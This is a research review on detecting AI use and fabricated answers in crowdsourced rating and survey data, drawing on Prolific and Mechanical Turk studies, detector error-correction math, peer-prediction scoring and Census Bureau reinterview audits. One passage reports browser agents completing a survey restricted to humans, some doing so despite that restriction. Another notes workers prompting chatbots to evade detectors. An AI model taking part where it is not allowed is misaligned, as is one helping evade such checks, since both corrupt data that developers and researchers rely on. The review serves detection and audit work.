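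The task page also logged every keystroke and paste. The researchers kept this log out of the classifier to use it as a separate check. Five summaries contained no pasted text, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written. The other 41 involved pasting, which is weak evidence of AI use because many workers pasted pieces of the abstract and rearranged them. But 13 of these summaries shared less than 10% of their text with the abstract, so the workers had evidently pasted from somewhere else. The classifier labeled 10 of those 13 as AI-generated, even at the strict cut-off.

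The log is stronger evidence that the classifier detects AI text than that it avoids flagging human text. The classifier was right about all five human-written texts, but by the same calculation used for five clean checks in an audit, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 45%.

### Requests and hurdles on Prolific

The three researchers then repeated the exercise on Prolific with three new colleagues, two of them from Prolific. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025) reports the experiments, which ran in July 2023. In the first, 161 workers summarised abstracts with no instructions about AI. Counting the summaries that the classifier rated more than 50% likely to involve AI gave an estimate of 33.3%. Averaging the probabilities, after adjusting them to be less overconfident, gave 35.2%, and correcting the count for the classifier's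 known errors gave 35.4%. All three estimates come from the same classifier, so they would share any mistake it made. GPTZero, a separate program, gave 28.5%.

The second experiment randomly split 720 workers into nine groups, which combined three kinds of request with three ways of showing the abstract. Workers got no request about AI, an indirect one ("in your own words"), or a direct one, which told them not to use ChatGPT and said that the researchers would be monitoring them. They saw the abstract as ordinary text, as an image that they couldn't copy, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

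The team measured AI use in three ways. One was the classifier. Another was a question at the end, with a promise that the answer would affect neither pay nor account. The third was a pair of heuristics that should almost never catch an innocent person. They looked for the blank lines that ChatGPT's website sometimes added to copied text, and for workers who finished faster than anyone could read and type. The preprint by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gives all three results for every group, in the order classifier / self-report / heuristics:

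| Request | Ordinary text | Text as image | Pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% / 15.8% / 10.9% | 21.5% / 10.4% / 2.6% | 24.1% / 4.9% / 1.2% |
| Indirect | 28.5% / 13.2% / 4.4% | 19.8% / 6.6% / 5.3% | 19.3% / 3.6% / 2.4% |
| Direct | 24.0% / 3.0% / 7.1% | 15.9% / 6.6% / 4.0% | 15.8% / 9.1% / 0.0% |

As measured by the classifier, a direct request combined with either hurdle cut AI use by a little over 40%, from 27.6% to about 16%. The indirect request had almost no effect. With about 80 workers in each group, most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

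In the first column, asking workers directly not to use AI lowered the classifier's estimate only from 27.6% to 24.0%, but it lowered the share who admitted using AI from 15.8% to 3.0%. Among the workers who were asked, the heuristics flagged more people than admitted using AI. The request seems to have mainly made workers less willing to admit AI use, although the groups are too small to be sure. For the same reason, a developer that bans chatbots and then surveys its raters about them may underestimate how many use them.

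The heuristics caught 31 workers, of whom only 11 admitted using AI. About 8% of workers across all nine groups admitted it. If AI users in those groups admitted it at the same rate as the 31, a rough estimate of the true share would be 23%, close to the classifier's average of 22%. But 31 people is a small sample, and the same calculation could reasonably give anything from 16% to 44%.

Summaries that the classifier attributed to AI retained 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for those it attributed to people. Asking workers directly not to use AI made summaries slightly worse on this measure. But the AI summaries were much more alike, which matters more for preference data than for summaries, because the developer is paying to find out how people's opinions differ.

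### Surveys since 2025

These figures are more than three years old, and summarising is a task that suits chatbots very well. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) examined AI use in an ordinary opinion survey. In July and August 2025, they asked 250 Americans how they felt about drones collecting their data, using both multiple-choice and open questions.

The researchers didn't use a classifier. They suspected someone of using AI if that person copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. Where the page blocked pasting, the researchers had to judge each response by hand.

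| Platform | Version of the survey | People | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | 5 minutes, asked not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes, pasting blocked | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, but AI use may not explain all of it. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had internet addresses closely related to another participant's, while none of the Prolific participants did. Some of the 49 accounts may have belonged to the same few people, which would make their entries impersonated as well as fabricated.

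The deterrents are harder to judge. None of the 50 people who promised to work without AI showed signs of using it, but zero out of 50 only supports a claim of "under 6%", so the request may have stopped AI use or barely reduced it from 8%. Blocking paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the suspected share, but 29% of the responses were then useless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies. Another 14% arrived with no keystroke data, which suggests that those participants had switched off the blocking script. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copy and paste enabled because blocking it gave them worse data, though they add that the platform may have contributed more to the problem than the block did.

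They also found that the text and the choices in one response can come from different sources. The survey had a multiple-choice comprehension question that the leading chatbots answered correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them. Only 67% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of everyone else. The suspected AI users probably had a chatbot write the long answers and clicked through the rest themselves without reading. If raters do the same when asked to choose between responses and justify their choice in writing, the choice next to an AI-written comment may be worse than the one the chatbot would have made.

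Completion time didn't help identify AI use either. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, workers who admitted using AI finished about 22% faster than the others, but in Xu and Malkin's survey the suspected users took longer, with a median of 10 minutes against 6, though that difference could be chance. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two signs researchers most often rely on are a fast finish and a style that sounds like AI. Its survey covered 155 researchers, nine of whom admitted using AI to fill it in. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. Among those with more than five years' experience the figure was 60%, so some of the others had probably missed them.

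At the other extreme, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram judged all 456 comments from a Prolific study to be entirely human. The strength of this evidence depends on the detector's sensitivity. If Pangram catches 90% of AI text of this kind, the results support a rate of AI-written comments below 0.8%, but if it catches only 10%, they support only a rate below 7%.

Workers may also hand the whole task to a browser agent, an AI that operates web pages by itself. Xu and Malkin found no sign of this in 2025, so in February 2026 they tested three agents on their own survey. Gemini refused every time. Claude and Perplexity often finished, but when the instructions limited the survey to people, Claude refused all 30 attempts and Perplexity completed 7 out of 30. When they did finish, both nearly always reported that they were AI. Telling them to avoid detection made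 them refuse more often. A determined cheat could write a better prompt or choose an agent that refuses less often, so this behavior isn't a dependable safeguard.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

A detector misses some AI text, which lowers its raw count, and flags some human text, which raises it. If both error rates are known, the count can be corrected with simple algebra.

Let p be the true share of texts that involved AI, and q the share that the detector flags. The formula for flagged accounts on a monitored platform applies here too:

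q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Moving the constant term to the left gives

q − (1 − specificity) = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and dividing by the bracket on the right gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 12% of the written justifications in a dataset. The true share written by AI is then (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%. Out of 1,000 justifications, AI wrote about 82. The detector correctly flags 74 of these and wrongly flags 46 of the 918 that people wrote, for a total of 120. The formula doesn't identify which of the 120 AI wrote, but estimating the share doesn't require that.

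The correction also widens the margin of error, which has to be divided by the same 0.85. With 1,000 texts, a margin of 2.0 percentage points around the 12% becomes 2.4 points around the 8.2%. A worse detector has a smaller divisor and so a wider margin. If sensitivity and specificity add up to only 100%, the detector is no better than chance, and the formula fails because the divisor is zero.

The larger problem is where the two error rates come from. A developer will usually have them from a vendor's brochure or an academic test, which means other writers, other tasks and last year's chatbots. Here is what the same 12% would mean if the detector behaved differently on the developer's own data:

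| What changed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 95% | 8.2% |
| Raters use a newer chatbot that the detector often misses | 50% | 95% | 15.6% |
| The raters' own style is closer to a chatbot's | 90% | 90% | 2.5% |
| Their style is closer still | 90% | 85% | −4.0% |

The last result is impossible, so the developer can at least tell that something is wrong. The others look plausible. A developer that kept using the old 90% and 95% would report 8.2% in every row and have no way of noticing the problem.

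When AI use is uncommon, errors in specificity distort the estimate more than errors in sensitivity, and specificity is also hard to measure well. If the detector correctly classified 95 of 100 texts known to be human, the 95% interval for its specificity would run from about 89% to 98%. Across that interval, the formula gives a corrected share of 1% to 12%, before any allowance for newer chatbots.

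A classifier's error rates are likely to change with the text it is used on. In their review of the detection literature, Velutharambath and colleagues note that detectors get substantially worse when someone paraphrases the AI's text or when the subject is unfamiliar, and that they transfer poorly to text that a person and an AI wrote together. Raters who tell the chatbot to drop its telltale habits, as one Outlier worker described doing, deliberately lower the classifier's sensitivity. Even the careful Prolific study took its error rates from the classifier's training data, on which classifiers tend to perform best. Correcting for those error rates raised the study's estimate only slightly, from 33.3% to 35.4%, and the correction is only as reliable as the error rates themselves.

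### When the entry is only a choice

Text classifiers can't detect AI use when a rater only picks A or B, because a choice copied from an AI is recorded the same way as the rater's own.

A developer could ask a chatbot the same question and see whether its answer matches the rater's, but a single match is weak evidence of copying. Suppose 10% of raters copy a chatbot, that copiers match the developer's chatbot 90% of the time, and that honest raters match it 70% of the time because the better answer is often obvious. A match then raises the probability that the rater is a copier from 10% to 12.5%. The difference is clearer over 180 choices, where a copier would match about 162 times and a typical honest rater about 126 times. But an honest rater whose taste is close to the chatbot's would also match it about 162 times, and a developer that removed such people would be discarding real feedback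 because of the opinions it expressed.

Some researchers instead monitor what raters do on the page. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) had Prolific workers read Reddit posts and label how distressed the writer was, with no writing required. They banned AI and had the page flag anyone who selected and copied a post's text. At the screening stage, they flagged 38% of the people who started. The flag's specificity is unknown. People also copy text to look up a term, so Xu and Malkin didn't treat copying alone as suspicious. The flag also misses raters who photograph the screen with a phone.

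### Scoring raters against one another

When nobody knows the right answers, peer prediction methods assess each person's answers by how well they predict other people's. Zhang and colleagues designed their version, which compares raters' agreement with a chatbot's answers, for data with no text.

The buyer first has a chatbot answer the questions and sorts them by its answers. Take the pile where the chatbot chose A. For each question in the pile that a rater answered, the method picks another rater who answered it too. The rater gains a point if the two agree. The method then compares the rater's answer with the other person's answer to a different question from the same pile, and takes a point away if those agree. It does the same for the pile where the chatbot chose B and averages the results, giving each pile weight according to its size. In symbols, with Z for the chatbot's answer,

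score = Σ P(Z = k) × [P(agree on the same question | Z = k) − P(agree on different questions | Z = k)],

where the sum runs over the chatbot's possible answers k.

The subtraction exposes a copier. Suppose honest raters choose A on 70% of the questions in the first pile. Two of them would agree on 58% of unrelated questions by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), but they agree 75% of the time on the same question because both have read it. Each earns 0.75 − 0.58 = 0.17. A rater who copied the chatbot says A every time in this pile. Other people say A 70% of the time, whether on the same question or a different one, so the copier earns 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. Someone clicking at random agrees half the time in both cases and also earns nothing. An honest rater who often agrees with the chatbot can still earn points on questions where they and other people see something it missed.

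For finer scales, such as a preference from 0 to 4, two answers count as agreeing if they appear together on the same question more often than they would by chance.

In practice, the copier's chatbot and the buyer's won't always give the same answer. Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees for this case, each with its own condition. The first covers every possible way of cheating, including forming an opinion and then mixing it with the AI's. It requires that once the buyer knows its own chatbot's answer, the answers from the cheaters' chatbots give almost no further information about the right answer or about each other. The second covers only simple cheating, where a rater sometimes answers honestly and otherwise copies or guesses. It holds if two honest raters agree more, beyond what the buyer's chatbot explains, than two copiers do and more than a copier and an honest rater do.

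The team tested these conditions with five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on data that included 10,461 comparisons of AI answers by raters recruited through Prolific. The strict condition failed because even two runs of one model had more in common than a third run could account for. When the buyer used the same model as the cheaters, the looser condition held in every case but one. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where two copies of GPT-4 scored 0.256 on the team's measure of leftover agreement and two people scored 0.225. The guarantee for simple cheating therefore failed for the strongest model tested, on the kind of data used to train reward models.

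The method still did fairly well there. The researchers replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common answer. Success was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen honest rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The method averaged 0.85, while the four alternatives averaged between 0.65 and 0.70. In the worst tenth of runs, it scored 0.77 or lower, while the others scored 0.45 or lower, which means they tended to rank cheaters above honest raters. The method probably worked despite the failed condition because copiers were a minority and it mostly compared them with people who weren't copying.

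The new method isn't always the best choice. When the cheaters copied GPT-3.5, it scored 0.91, while a standard 1979 algorithm that estimates each rater's reliability scored 0.96 on the same data. If every cheater uses a different chatbot, their answers look like ordinary outliers, and the old methods catch them.

The test probably makes the method look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the simulated copiers used the same model as the buyer, whereas a real buyer has to guess which chatbots its raters currently use. The team suggests scoring every rater against several models and keeping each rater's lowest score, which helps if the model the rater used is among them. Second, the simulated cheaters were deliberately simple. However, the researchers had to assume that all the original raters were honest, and any cheaters among them would have made the method look worse than it is.

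An AUC of 0.85 is also less useful than it sounds to a developer who wants to act on the scores. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, it allows a cut-off that catches about 77% of cheaters and passes about 77% of honest raters. If 5% of raters cheat, this cut-off would flag 26% of all raters, and 85% of those flagged would be honest. The correction formula could in principle recover the 5% from the 26%, but only if the developer knew both 77% rates for its own raters, which a simulation can't provide.

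### Comparing the records with workers' chat histories

The classifiers, paste logs and peer scores are all indirect evidence of AI use, drawn from what the worker submitted or did on the page. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, instead matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to their Prolific records by time. The workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly and agreed to donate both sets of data, which covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

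ChatGPT had helped with 1.00% of the submissions, and the rate showed no detectable rise in more than three years, even as chatbots improved enormously. This is consistent with the earlier 35%, which came from a single task that the researchers had picked because chatbots are good at it. The 35% therefore can't be assumed to hold for crowdwork in general.

AI use was also concentrated among a few workers. Twenty-one workers, about 5% of the total, produced 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.40% instead of 1.00%. Because of this clustering, the 95% interval for the overall rate is 0.72% to 1.32%, about 13 times as wide as it would be if all the submissions were independent. The design effect is roughly 170, so the 712,930 submissions give about as much precision as 4,200 independent ones.

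About 53% of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's own AI detector screens only open-ended text, so it would not have checked those answers. The researchers who posted the studies approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI.

Sehgal and colleagues separately surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. The others reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, and comparing lists with and without the statement about AI use gave an estimate of 14%. Among the 408 donors, the records showed at least one case for 68%. Survey respondents may have forgotten or denied using AI, and the donors were heavier users of ChatGPT than the survey group. False alarms could also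 have inflated the 68%. The average donor had about 1,750 submissions, and a false alarm in just one submission per thousand would give someone with that many an 83% chance of at least one. The same false alarms would add only 0.1 points to the 1.00% figure for submissions.

The study may have missed some AI use, because three-quarters of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month and the researchers couldn't see those conversations. On the other hand, choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raised the measured rate. The team also still needed an AI model to decide whether a conversation had contributed to an answer, and they checked the model's decisions against human judgement on only 100 submissions.

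Even so, the chat histories come much closer to out-of-band verification than a text classifier does. They come from a company with no stake in the Prolific study, and the workers donated them months before anyone asked for their Prolific records, so they had little reason to delete anything incriminating. A developer could use such evidence to calibrate its own detector. It would draw raters at random, check chat histories or screen recordings to see what they had done, and count how often the detector was right. The resulting sensitivity and specificity would apply to the developer's own task and raters, and to the chatbots those raters use now.

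The difficulty is getting people to take part. Sehgal and colleagues started with 767 weekly users who had already donated their chats, and 425 of them also shared their Prolific records. The other 342 used ChatGPT about as much each day, which is mildly reassuring, but an audit would have to count them all as unresolved.

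## Recontacting survey respondents to catch invented interviews

Survey agencies had to deal with invented answers long before chatbots existed. An interviewer who gets no reply at a door can sit on the kerb and fill in the questionnaire alone, which is known as curbstoning. Agencies usually check for it by going back to the household and asking whether anyone interviewed them. This second contact is called a reinterview or a back-check, and the US Census Bureau has decades of records on how well it works.

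A survey agency can check an interviewer's work by asking the household, which has little reason to lie. Nobody else is present when a rater picks A or B, so an AI developer mostly has to ask raters about their own work. If reinterviews prove difficult even with a neutral witness, auditing raters will probably be harder.

### How the Census Bureau checks its interviewers

The Census Bureau's Current Population Survey produces the US unemployment rate from interviews with about 60,000 households a month. *Using Statistical Models for Sample Design of a Reinterview Program* (Li, Brick and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Bureau chooses which interviews to check. It first samples interviewers, selecting each one between one and four times in a 15-month cycle. It selects those with less than five years on the survey more often, because earlier studies found that they falsify interviews more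 often. The Bureau then draws five interviews from each newer interviewer and eight from each experienced one, for a total of about 2% of all interviews. Regional offices can add cases they find suspicious, but the paper's figures exclude these.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Unsubstantiated Allegations that the Philadelphia Regional Office Manipulated the Unemployment Survey* (2014), the reinterviewer follows a script on a laptop to ask whether the interviewer really visited or phoned, whether the recorded details are accurate, and what the interviewer was like. The reinterviewer doesn't repeat the survey. The sample also includes homes that the interviewer recorded as vacant, because an interviewer can avoid an interview by calling an occupied home vacant. A Census Bureau study in the 1980s found this to be one of the two most common kinds of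 falsification, along with inventing the whole interview.

If the household's account conflicts with the record, the interviewer gets a "Five-Day Letter" and has five days to explain the discrepancy. The supervisor either accepts the explanation and closes the matter or opens an investigation, which can confirm falsification, clear the interviewer, find only a breach of procedure, or end without a conclusion. The regional director approves the result, and penalties range from retraining to dismissal.

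### What the detected rates mean

Li and colleagues report the outcomes of 44,777 randomly chosen CPS reinterviews between January 2004 and June 2006:

| Outcome | Interviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never suspected | 44,458 | 99.29% |
| Suspected, then cleared | 139 | 0.31% |
| Confirmed as falsified | 41 | 0.09% |
| Still suspected after investigation | 65 | 0.15% |
| Inconclusive | 74 | 0.17% |

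The confirmed rate is 0.09%, but the last two rows contain more than three times as many interviews as the confirmed row. If those were all false too, the rate would be 0.40%. An agency that reports only confirmed cases is therefore reporting the lowest rate consistent with its evidence.

Other figures look higher partly because they measure different things. Between October 2007 and September 2012, the Bureau confirmed that 78 of 10,266 CPS interviewers, or about 0.8%, had falsified at least one case. That figure includes interviewers who invented a single interview, no matter how many they conducted honestly. *Falsification in Surveys*, a task force report by DeMatteis, Young and colleagues (2020), cites rates from 0.4% to 6.5% for different Bureau surveys in the 1980s.

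A low rate of confirmed falsification can also mean that the check is weak. In the Philadelphia region, the Bureau had confirmed falsification by 14 of 889 interviewers, or 1.6%, about twice the national figure. The Inspector General could not tell whether Philadelphia's interviewers cheated more or its reinterviewers were better at catching them.

Households can also be wrong about whether they were interviewed. DeMatteis and colleagues cite a 1969 study in which 14 of 100 people whom nobody had interviewed said that someone had. If CPS respondents made this mistake at the same rate, reinterviews would miss about one in seven invented interviews, and the confirmed rate of 0.09% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.11%. The unresolved cases could require a much larger correction. An interviewer might also record a friend's phone number, much as a fraudster might forge a reply to a financial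 auditor.

### Supervisors who checked their own staff

The Inspector General's 2014 investigation began with a Bureau employee's complaint that the Philadelphia office had falsified survey data. A few weeks later, media reports alleged that the office had faked the unemployment figures before the 2012 presidential election. The investigators found no evidence that managers had ordered any falsification or that the office had manipulated the unemployment rate, but they found a serious weakness in the reinterviews. The supervisors who managed the interviewers were also responsible for checking them, and the Bureau judged those supervisors partly on their interviewers' performance, so confirming a falsification could make a supervisor's own results look worse. The Bureau had already avoided this problem in the census it runs every ten years by giving interviewing and quality control separate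 staff and managers.

The Philadelphia office kept giving work to one interviewer who repeatedly failed reinterviews. Philadelphia's interviewers completed about 30 CPS cases a month on average, but he had 99 in January 2010, more than anyone else in the region. He received six Five-Day Letters between July and September. The office gave him no CPS work in October and November, then resumed in December and continued until his dismissal the following August. He had complained of discrimination and accused a supervisor of ordering him to falsify data, and managers said they feared that taking his work away would look like retaliation. The reinterviews had detected the problem, but the office had no firm rule for handling an interviewer who kept failing them.

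The Inspector General recommended an independent check, and the Bureau moved reinterviews to central call centres. The CPS made the change in February 2015 and the National Crime Victimization Survey in April 2016. Savage's *Moving from Decentralized to Centralized Reinterview* compares the results before and after.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime survey: reinterviews completed | 79.1% | 77.3% | 73.6% | 72.6% |
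| Crime survey: suspected falsification | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| CPS: reinterviews completed | 79.8% | 76.4% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| CPS: suspected falsification | 0.9% | 2.0% | 4.4% | 4.9% |

The crime survey's completion rate fell from 79% to 73%. Most of that fall came before the call centres took over, so they can't be the main cause. Savage attributes the fall to high turnover among the survey's staff and to new computers, which field staff had to learn to use on the job in 2015.

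Neither the suspected nor the confirmed cases can show how much falsification supervisors had hidden, if any. Suspected cases rose, but in January 2015 the Bureau also began to treat three kinds of discrepancy as automatic grounds for suspicion, and Savage says that inexperienced call-centre staff raised more false alarms. After investigation, the confirmed rate stayed below 1% on average across the surveys. The stronger argument for independent checkers is that a low rate is hard to interpret when it comes from people with a reason to find nothing.

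It was also hard to keep the checks independent. About half of the call centres' cases had to go back to field interviewers because the phone number was wrong, the household blocked the call, or the respondent preferred to talk in person. Some of those cases presumably went to colleagues of the interviewer being checked.

### Missing checks and dropped leads

Nine years later, in the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *The Census Bureau Needs to Improve Its Performance Management Processes* (2023), auditors looked at how many of the planned reinterviews took place. The Bureau's target was to complete 80% of eligible cases. It doesn't count a case as eligible if, for example, the respondent refuses, isn't at home, or speaks a language the reinterviewer doesn't. The last column of this table, for the 2021 fiscal year, puts those cases back in:

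| Survey | Drawn | Eligible | Completed | Official completion rate | Completed out of all drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | 24,500 | 18,500 | 15,500 | 83.8% | 63% |
| American Housing Survey | 13,000 | 9,100 | 7,200 | 79.1% | 55% |
| Consumer spending, interviews | 5,100 | 2,600 | 2,200 | 84.6% | 43% |
| Consumer spending, diaries | 2,500 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 90.9% | 40% |

The survey with the best official rate checked the smallest share of the cases it sampled. The crime survey's 73% also excludes ineligible cases, so its true coverage was lower. An audit of preference data would have to count as unresolved every case that dropped out.

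Many reinterviews also came late. The Bureau aims to finish them within 14 days, while respondents still remember the interview. The CPS met this target, but reinterviews for the housing survey took 47 days on average in 2019 and 43 in 2021, because the Bureau didn't have enough staff. Those for the spending diaries took about 32 days, partly because the count began two weeks before households had finished their diaries.

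The Bureau never investigated half of the discrepancies that reinterviews found on the CPS, or 82% of those in the consumer spending interviews. Three kinds went to investigators automatically: the household said that nobody had contacted it, the interviewer had recorded an occupied home as vacant or otherwise ineligible, or the interviewer hadn't used the laptop. Managers decided whether to investigate the rest, and didn't record their reasons when they decided against it. Most discrepancies are minor, so many of those decisions were probably right, but nobody can now check which ones.

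Confirming that an interviewer had falsified data did little to change the data. In the 2019 to 2021 fiscal years, the U.S. Census Bureau confirmed 39 falsified cases by 27 interviewers on its Current Population Survey (CPS). Twenty-four of these interviewers had completed more than 21,000 interviews in that period, about 0.9% of the survey, and the Bureau redid none of those interviews. Interviewers collect CPS data in ten days, which leaves almost no time to reinterview anyone before the figures are due. Ten of the 27 still worked for the Bureau at the time of the audit. The Bureau kept no central list of people who had falsified data and left, so regional managers had to remember their names in case they applied again.

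The Inspector General still concluded that the Bureau's data were generally reliable, and the Bureau accepted all the recommendations. A developer has more time for checks than the CPS schedule allows, because it can hold a delivery back from training until they are finished. It would need to agree with the vendor beforehand on what happens to an account's other 4,000 entries if one entry turns out to be false.

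### Aiming reinterviews at likely falsifications

At the confirmed rate of 0.09%, CPS reinterviewers had to recontact about 1,100 households for each falsified interview they caught. Li and colleagues tested whether the Bureau could catch more with the same number of calls by using what it already knew about each interview.

They took the random reinterviews from 2004 to 2006 and labelled 126 as falsified, including those still under suspicion. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an interview is false from a few facts about it. Other things being equal, the odds of falsification were 41% lower for experienced interviewers and 58% lower for interviews completed in the scheduled week. The odds were 82% lower for a long telephone interview than for a household where the interviewer reported no interview.

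The team compared the Bureau's existing method with three ways of using these probabilities. One gave each interview a chance of selection in proportion to its predicted probability. Another, the truncated design, drew only from the most suspicious fifth of interviews. The stratified design took 75% of its sample from that fifth and 25% from the rest. To avoid testing the model on the data it had learned from, the team fitted it to one 15-month cycle and applied it to the other. The table gives the number of known falsified interviews that each method would catch on average:

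| Method | First cycle (73 known) | Second cycle (53 known) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 1.90 | 1.76 |
| In proportion to probability | 3.31 | 2.57 |
| Truncated | 3.96 | 3.02 |
| Stratified | 3.31 | 2.52 |

The numbers are small because a new 2–3% sample would include only a few of the known cases. Even so, the truncated design caught 72% more than the existing method in one cycle and 108% more in the other, with no extra reinterviews.

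A simulation gave similar results. The team used the model to decide which of 59,891 interviews from one month would be false, then drew samples of about 1,800. The existing method caught 6.5 false interviews on average, the stratified design 12.1 and the truncated design 14.6. When they left an important fact out of the model, the last two figures fell to 10.2 and 11.7. The two designs would probably do less well in practice, since real interviewers don't falsify according to a formula.

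Earlier experiments at the Bureau found even larger gains from targeting. DeMatteis and colleagues describe one in which 1,706 random checks exposed one falsifying interviewer and 1,737 targeted checks exposed ten. In another, targeted reinterviews caught three of 83 interviewers (3.6%), compared with 0.2% for random reinterviews. Three people is too few for a precise comparison, but targeted checks had the higher detection rate in each of these experiments.

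### Getting an overall rate from a targeted sample

Targeting suspicious interviews helps an agency catch cheats, but a developer that wants to know the share of invalid feedback would get too high an estimate from a sample chosen this way.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 entries, of which 20,000 look suspicious. A developer checks 750 of the suspicious entries and finds 45 invalid, then checks 250 of the other 80,000 and finds 5 invalid. That makes 50 invalid entries in 1,000 checks, or 5%, but the true share is probably much lower. Each suspicious entry it checked stands for 20,000/750, or about 27 entries, while each of the others stands for 80,000/250, or 320. These numbers are the weights. Applying them gives

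45 × 26.7 + 5 × 320 = 1,200 + 1,600 = 2,800 invalid entries, or 2.8%.

More than half of the estimated invalid entries are in the group that looked fine. If the developer had used all 1,000 checks on the suspicious group, it would have found about 60 invalid entries instead of 50, but it would have learned nothing about the other 1,600. Weighting can't correct for that, because an entry with no chance of selection has no weight.

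A simple random sample of 1,000 would have found about 28 invalid entries, with a margin of error of 1.0 percentage point. The stratified sample of the same size finds 50, but its margin is wider, at 1.4 points, because five entries with a weight of 320 account for so much of the total. Its estimate of the overall share is about as precise as one from 510 random checks.

Li and colleagues favoured the stratified design because it makes the weights less unequal. With selection in proportion to probability, the largest weight would have been 400 times the smallest, so finding a single invented interview among the unsuspicious ones could have changed the estimate substantially. With the stratified design, the largest weight is only 12 times the smallest. They calculate that weights this unequal raise the variance of an average by a factor of about 2.6. The factor in the example is closer to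 2, because the heavily weighted group has fewer invalid entries and so varies less. Sampling the unsuspicious group also lets an agency notice when falsifiers have changed their habits and the model needs refitting.

Weights matter even when the auditor isn't targeting suspects. *How to Catch a Falsifier* (Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova, 2022) examines a German survey of refugees in which one of the 98 interviewers invented all 289 of her interviews, 6.0% of the total. If an auditor had checked five interviews from every interviewer, hers would have made up only about 1% of the checks. Each of her five would have needed a weight of 289/5, or about 58, to restore the correct 6.0%. A rented account that works around the clock would cause the same problem in a preference dataset if the auditor checked the same number of items from every account and didn't weight the results.

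### Why SHARE could confirm so few suspicions

The Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE) interviews people aged 50 and over. After its sixth wave, the survey agency in one country reported that a regional group of interviewers had made up interviews with people they never visited. In *Preventing interview falsifications during fieldwork*, Bergmann, Schuller and Malter (2019) tested a detection method on 686 such interviews by 18 interviewers.

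Cluster analysis, which puts similar interviews together, sorted the interviews into two groups. It compared features such as how long the interview took, how often the interviewer had tried to reach the household, how many interviews the interviewer completed per day, and how much the respondent's recorded weight had changed since the previous wave. One group contained 622 of the 686 invented interviews (91%) and only 117 of the 2,487 genuine ones (5%).

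The method did less well in the seventh wave, in 2017, when nobody knew who was cheating. The algorithm splits interviews into two groups even if everyone is honest, and its first run split them 48% to 52%. The team therefore narrowed the list with a second model, flagging an interview only if the model gave it a probability above 95% of belonging to the suspicious group. They flagged an interviewer only if more than half of their interviews were flagged. The 95% refers to the chance that an interview resembles the suspicious group, not the chance that it was invented.

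The survey agencies had to recontact at least three households for each flagged interviewer, and all of the interviewer's households if anything looked wrong. The first round covered nine interviewers and confirmed nothing. By the end of the wave, the results were as follows:

| Type of check | Interviews checked | Confirmed inventions | Rate | Interviewers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 1,226 | 52 | 4.2% | 2 |
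| Random | 28,719 | 67 | 0.2% | 4 |

Targeted checks found about 18 times as many invented interviews per interview checked as random checks did. But the random checks caught twice as many interviewers, none of whom the model had flagged. The comparison depends on six interviewers, so one more or one fewer would have changed it a lot.

Many of the flagged interviewers were probably honest. In other cases, the agency couldn't reach the household after several calls and sometimes a visit, or a very old respondent couldn't remember an interview that the interviewer insisted had taken place. Bergmann and colleagues had to count these cases as valid, so the 4.2% is a minimum. The 1,174 flagged interviews they list as valid include an unknown number that an auditor would call unresolved.

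The research team also couldn't do the checking itself, because only the survey agencies could legally contact the interviewers. Bergmann and colleagues point out that both the agencies and the institutes that run the surveys benefit from high response rates, which interviewers can report by inventing interviews. In the German refugee survey, the woman who made up all her interviews reported a response rate of 86%, while honest interviewers achieved 48%. A developer that sends its vendor a list of suspicious accounts and waits for a verdict would be in a similar position to the SHARE team.

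### Which cheap checks are worth running

Recontacting people is slow, so it helps to know how much an agency can learn from records it already has. The software used by the AmericasBarometer, a survey of political opinion across the Americas, records parts of each interview, the interviewer's location and every button press. In *How to Get Better Survey Data More Efficiently* (2020), Cohen and Warner tested how well 141 checks predicted which interviews the project had cancelled for poor quality. They used 13,253 interviews from nine countries, of which the project had cancelled 933 (7%).

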